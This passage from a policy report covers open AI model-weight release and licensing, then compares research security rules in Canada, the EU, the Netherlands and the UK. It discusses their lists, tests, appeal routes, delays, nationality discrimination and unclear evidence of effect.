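In 2025, BIS compared each closed model with what was already freely available and saw no point in controlling anything weaker. The same comparison is still useful for judging a proposed open release. Publishing a model slightly worse than one from Moonshot adds little risk, but publishing one well ahead of every open model in finding software flaws or designing pathogens could add a great deal.

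Such a judgement must be made before release, but it need not involve an export licence. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks. That duty would also apply to harm inside the country, which export licences do not cover.

A licence would also face a constitutional problem, although the analogy with the encryption cases is imperfect because programmers exchange ideas by reading source code and nobody reads billions of weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections even so. A licensing law for weights could avoid the open-ended discretion and delay of the old encryption rules by defining the dangerous abilities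 in advance and giving officials a fixed number of days to test for them.

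## Research security rules based on sensitive fields

Most export controls apply when goods or information leave a country. Research security measures, which lie outside export control law, apply earlier, when a university hires someone, takes on a foreign partner or applies for a grant. They can cover all of machine learning, which no control list does, because the usual consequence is a lost grant or a refused visa rather than prosecution.

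Canada's research security rules depend on the field, the partner and whether the work is federally funded. Britain's depend on the field and the researcher's nationality. The American funding bans of 2026 depend mainly on the partner and can apply to research in any field.

### Canada's two lists

Since 1 May 2024, Canada has refused federal grants for research in sensitive fields if anyone on the team has current ties to certain foreign institutions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) sets out the rule. It covers university grants from the three federal granting agencies and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research facilities.

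The first list names 11 sensitive technology research areas, including artificial intelligence, quantum science and advanced weapons, according to Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence*. Each area has sub-categories, and only work in a sub-category counts. Machine learning is a sub-category with no threshold.

The second list names universities, institutes and laboratories with links to foreign military or state security bodies. It has more than 100 names, according to *Canada identifies over 100 foreign institutions that pose a national security threat*, a page by the compliance data company Kharon. All are in China, Iran or Russia, but the government calls its policy "country-agnostic" because it could add institutions from anywhere.

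The restrictions apply only when a project involves both a listed research field and someone from a listed institution. A Canadian professor can do sensitive research with a partner in Japan, and an employee of a listed university can join a federally funded history project.

According to an official briefing note (Government of Canada, 2024), the government left the Wuhan Institute of Virology off the second list because it meant the policy for fields in which researchers share information freely, whereas Canada's public health agency would already regulate work with a high-security virus laboratory.

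An application has to pass two tests:

1. **Field.** Will the grant help to produce knowledge that advances a listed technology? Merely using the technology does not count. If one project under the grant advances it, the whole application is sensitive.
2. **Partner.** Does any researcher on a sensitive grant work for a listed institution, hold an appointment or conduct research there, or receive its money or other support, such as software or laboratory access? If so, that person must end the connection or leave the team before the application can proceed.

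Past ties do not count, which is fair to people who studied at a listed university years ago but also lets through a researcher who resigned from one last week.

Everyone with a named role in the application signs a statement that they comply with the rule. Students without a named role don't sign, but must still follow it. Twice a year, officials check a small random sample of awarded grants. A false statement can lead to repayment of the grant and, in serious cases, a permanent ban on federal funding.

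Publication counts as an activity under the grant, so the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* warns that naming a co-author from a listed institution could be a breach, although no official can use the policy to block a paper. There are two exceptions. A researcher who left the project before joining a listed institution can still get credit for earlier work. Large international consortia can also keep their customary lists of hundreds or thousands of authors if those from listed institutions took no direct part in the funded research.

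### What Canada has published about results

The Canadian government promised the policy's first results for late 2025, but in July 2026 its page of annual reports still listed nothing later than 2023–24. The best available figures are for a related policy, the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, which have applied since 2021 to certain grants with a private company as a partner. The table's figures come from the government's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*.

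| | July 2021–March 2023 | April 2023–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,739 | 1,140 |
| Refused on national security grounds | 32 (1.8%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Funded with extra security conditions | 1 | 9 |
| Rejected on scientific merit | 567 | 364 |

In the second period, the funding agencies sent only 24 applications to the public safety ministry for a security review. Refusals may have fallen because applicants had learned to manage risks. The share who identified their project's risks correctly rose from 47% to 65%. Researchers may also have stopped proposing partnerships they expected officials to reject. The second period also included a new biomedical programme, which had no security refusals. The published totals do not show which of these explains the fall.

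### The EU recommendation

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) begins by placing openness, international cooperation and academic freedom "at the core of world-class research and innovation". The official announcement, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), identifies three main risks: unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference, and violations of ethics or research integrity.

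The recommendation is non-binding guidance for the Commission, member states and the research community. It gives nobody the power to stop a paper from being published, and it provides for no decisions that a researcher could appeal. A national funder could still make the advice a condition of its grants, making it binding on researchers who accept the money.

### The Dutch screening plan

The Netherlands tried to go further. In 2022 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, announced background checks on researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. A draft law followed in April 2025. It covered fields such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and applied to everyone regardless of origin, the IT magazine Computable reported. The plan would have screened about 8,000 people a year, according to *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* (Pascoe, 2026).

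On 11 June 2026 a later education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament that such broad screening was not feasible. Her letter, the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), gives several reasons:

- The draft did not identify precisely where screening was necessary, so there could have been far more checks than planned.
- Universities would have had to publish which of their units were sensitive, which the minister considered undesirable.
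- Few people understand both the latest technology and the threats to national security, and they work in many different organisations.
- The education inspectorate could not tell whether it would be able to enforce the law, partly because the meaning of "access" to technology was unclear.
- The costs to government would probably be much higher than expected.

Control lists use thresholds to specify what they cover. A law that requires background checks must also specify which laboratories or projects make a check necessary, but publishing a precise list of laboratories would tell foreign intelligence services where to look.

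The governing coalition had wanted to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU. Letschert concluded that this restriction would not survive a legal challenge.

The Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a letter of 30 October, confirms that the minister is studying a "narrow" version. Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) reports that this version would have a shorter list of technologies and might leave out students. Letschert is also considering requiring universities to apply their own access rules instead. She hopes to report to parliament in spring 2027, so the Netherlands has no general screening law as of December 2026.

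For now, universities make most of these decisions. A government contact point has given them more than 640 opinions in four years, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Hoger Onderwijs-, Onderzoek- en Wetenschapsbeleid* (2026). But EU sanctions are binding and forbid the transfer of certain knowledge to North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia.

### The British scheme

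The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) screens researchers before they arrive. It covers postgraduate study and research in subjects that could contribute to advanced conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. The University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) for Academics/Researchers* explains that the scheme applies to people subject to immigration control, apart from exempt nationalities. Exempt nationalities include citizens of EU countries and the United States.

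The Foreign Office decides whether to issue a certificate. Anyone who needs one cannot get a visa for the course or job without it. Refused applicants have no formal right of appeal, but they can ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether the applicant is a risk.

Applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, a minister told MPs in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). Refusal figures are harder to find, but the Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 128 in 2020. The scheme's extension to researchers in 2021 probably explains part of the rise. The government declined to say how many Chinese applicants it had approved and refused, citing national security, according to Parallel Parliament.

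| | Binding? | Who decides | Appeal | Can it stop a paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's policy | Yes, for federal grants | Funding agencies, with security checks by the public safety ministry | The policy sets out no special procedure | No, but a co-author from a listed institution may breach the grant terms |
| EU recommendation | No | Governments, funders and universities | No decision to appeal against | No |
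| Dutch draft law of 2025 | Not in force | A government screening authority | Through the courts | No |
| UK's ATAS | Yes, for visas | Foreign Office | Judicial review only | No |

### A machine learning project with a defence university

Suppose a computer vision group wants to work with a Chinese military university that is on Canada's list. Together they would develop a method for training a program to recognise objects from fewer example pictures. They plan to publish everything, and nobody has told the group what else the partner might do with the results.

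In Graz, export law would probably not stop the group. Annex I has no entry for the method, and it is doubtful that the catch-all for conventional military uses applies to China. The group would have to notify the authorities if it knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction.

An American group would have to check the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a US licence to supply, even with many items that are not on the control lists. The listing could stop the group from shipping an ordinary computer to the partner, but would not stop it from sending results that qualify as fundamental research.

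A group in Montreal applying for a federal grant would fail both Canadian tests because its project advances machine learning and its partner's staff work for a listed institution. The group could drop the partner or pay for the work with private money, which the policy does not cover. It could also take a federal grant for the training method and continue an unrelated project with the same university, as long as the partner's staff had no access to the funded research. The first test would not apply if the group only used an existing program to count trees in satellite pictures.

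In Delft, the university's security advisers might tell the group to decline the project. No Dutch screening law would forbid it, but the advice could have much the same effect on a professor who needs the university to sign an agreement.

A Chinese colleague who came to work in the Manchester laboratory for a year would probably need ATAS clearance. The scheme would not cover a colleague who stayed in China and took part by video call, because no one would be applying for a visa.

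Once the group publishes, researchers at the defence university can read the paper wherever its authors live. But the restrictions can deny them the experience of working with the group, including early results, failed attempts that never reach a journal, and help when something goes wrong. Seema Malhotra, the minister who defended ATAS in the January debate, spoke of protecting skills, networks and relationships as well as knowledge. That is a reasonable aim, but progress towards it is harder to measure than the export of a chip.

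### Delays and lost collaborations

The Foreign Office handles 98% of ATAS applications within 30 working days. At 35,000 applications a year, about 700 people wait longer. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, had dealt with delays of up to six months at the University of St Andrews, where a tenth of the students who needed clearance had their start dates affected. This is consistent with the official figure, because even a six-week check can make someone late if they apply in August. The Russell Group of research universities had also told Chamberlain that applicants had gone to other countries and companies had pulled out of projects.

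Chamberlain described a Syrian academic whose father died while he was renewing his visa. He missed the funeral while waiting for officials to answer his request to travel. He still wanted to visit his family, but officials told him that if he left Britain he would have to restart both the visa application and the ATAS security check. When Chamberlain's staff phoned the Foreign Office, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was. Malhotra expressed regret and said the department had completed the check about 14 days after learning of the case. She promised faster sorting of applications, more help with complex cases and better IT.

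Canada's security reviews cause delays too. In 2023–24 its science and engineering agency met its deadline for 74% of decisions on partnership grants that did not need a security review, but only 14% of those that did. The agency plans to add ten weeks to the deadline for reviewed applications, which will give researchers a better idea of what to expect but won't get them their money any sooner.

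Universities also do much of the work. The University of Calgary's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report* records background reports on 852 organisations and people in one year.

In the Netherlands, hundreds of collaborations and job applications have fallen through because university security teams advised against them, according to the broadcaster NOS. The education ministry cites this figure and accepts that some academics feel less free, but says more and more institutions also see the checks as protection against covert foreign influence. The government is giving institutions €80 million for digital and physical security up to 2031. The universities' response to the draft screening law is titled *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid*, or "heavy burdens, appearance of security" (Nederlandse universiteiten, 2025).

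### Discrimination by nationality

ATAS openly treats people differently by nationality. An American who recently worked in a Chinese weapons laboratory is exempt, while a Chinese citizen who has lived in Paris since childhood is not. The Dutch draft avoided this by screening everyone, which meant many checks on people who posed no particular risk. The Dutch academy of sciences and the national research funder warn that a narrower version could still lead to unintended discrimination.

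Canada's test is whether a researcher has current ties to a listed institution. A Chinese citizen with no such ties can join any project, while an Australian with an honorary post at a listed institution cannot join a sensitive one. The government calls excluding people because of their ethnicity or country of origin "discriminatory and unacceptable".

Professors may avoid working with international partners or hiring certain students to be safe. In its summary of a 2025 conference, the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* describes researchers, especially those early in their careers, who do this because they misunderstand the rules.

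The Canadian government found that the partnership guidelines had no discernible effect on diversity. In the main grant programme, the success rate of applicants who identified as visible minorities rose from 59% to 70%. This is somewhat reassuring about how officials treat applications, but the annual report does not give the rate for other applicants in the programme. The success rate also excludes any students whom nervous professors never invited to join a project.

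### Does screening prevent harmful transfers?

None of the published Canadian, Dutch or British figures measures how many harmful transfers screening has prevented. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* relies on 24 interviews, programme documents and performance data. It finds that researchers are more aware of the risks, which is a plausible first step but does not establish that research is better protected. A refused grant shows that officials saw a danger, but not that knowledge would otherwise have reached a weapons programme or that the partner failed to get it elsewhere.

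The evidence on how people can evade the checks is better. A study by the research institute RAND Europe for the Dutch education ministry found that applicants can easily leave military projects or universities off their CVs, and that some forge diplomas. Cursor's *fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026) reports that RAND Europe also warned that such fraud is hard to detect when a foreign government helps. An earlier Dutch study had found that institutions check passports more thoroughly than CVs and references. Screening may therefore work better against people who disclose an awkward affiliation than against spies.

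RAND Europe recommends sharing more information, checking people more than once and cooperating across Europe so that knowledge does not leak through a neighbouring country. These measures could help detect false CVs, but repeated checks would add to delays.

Governments may have secret evidence that the rules have worked. They could also publish counts of joint papers with listed institutions before and after a rule took effect, without revealing any individual case. The House Select Committee on the CCP linked 1,400 papers to more than 300 Pentagon grants, so publication records can reveal at least some of these contacts. A fall in joint papers would show that researchers were working together less, but not that the partner's weapons programme had suffered.
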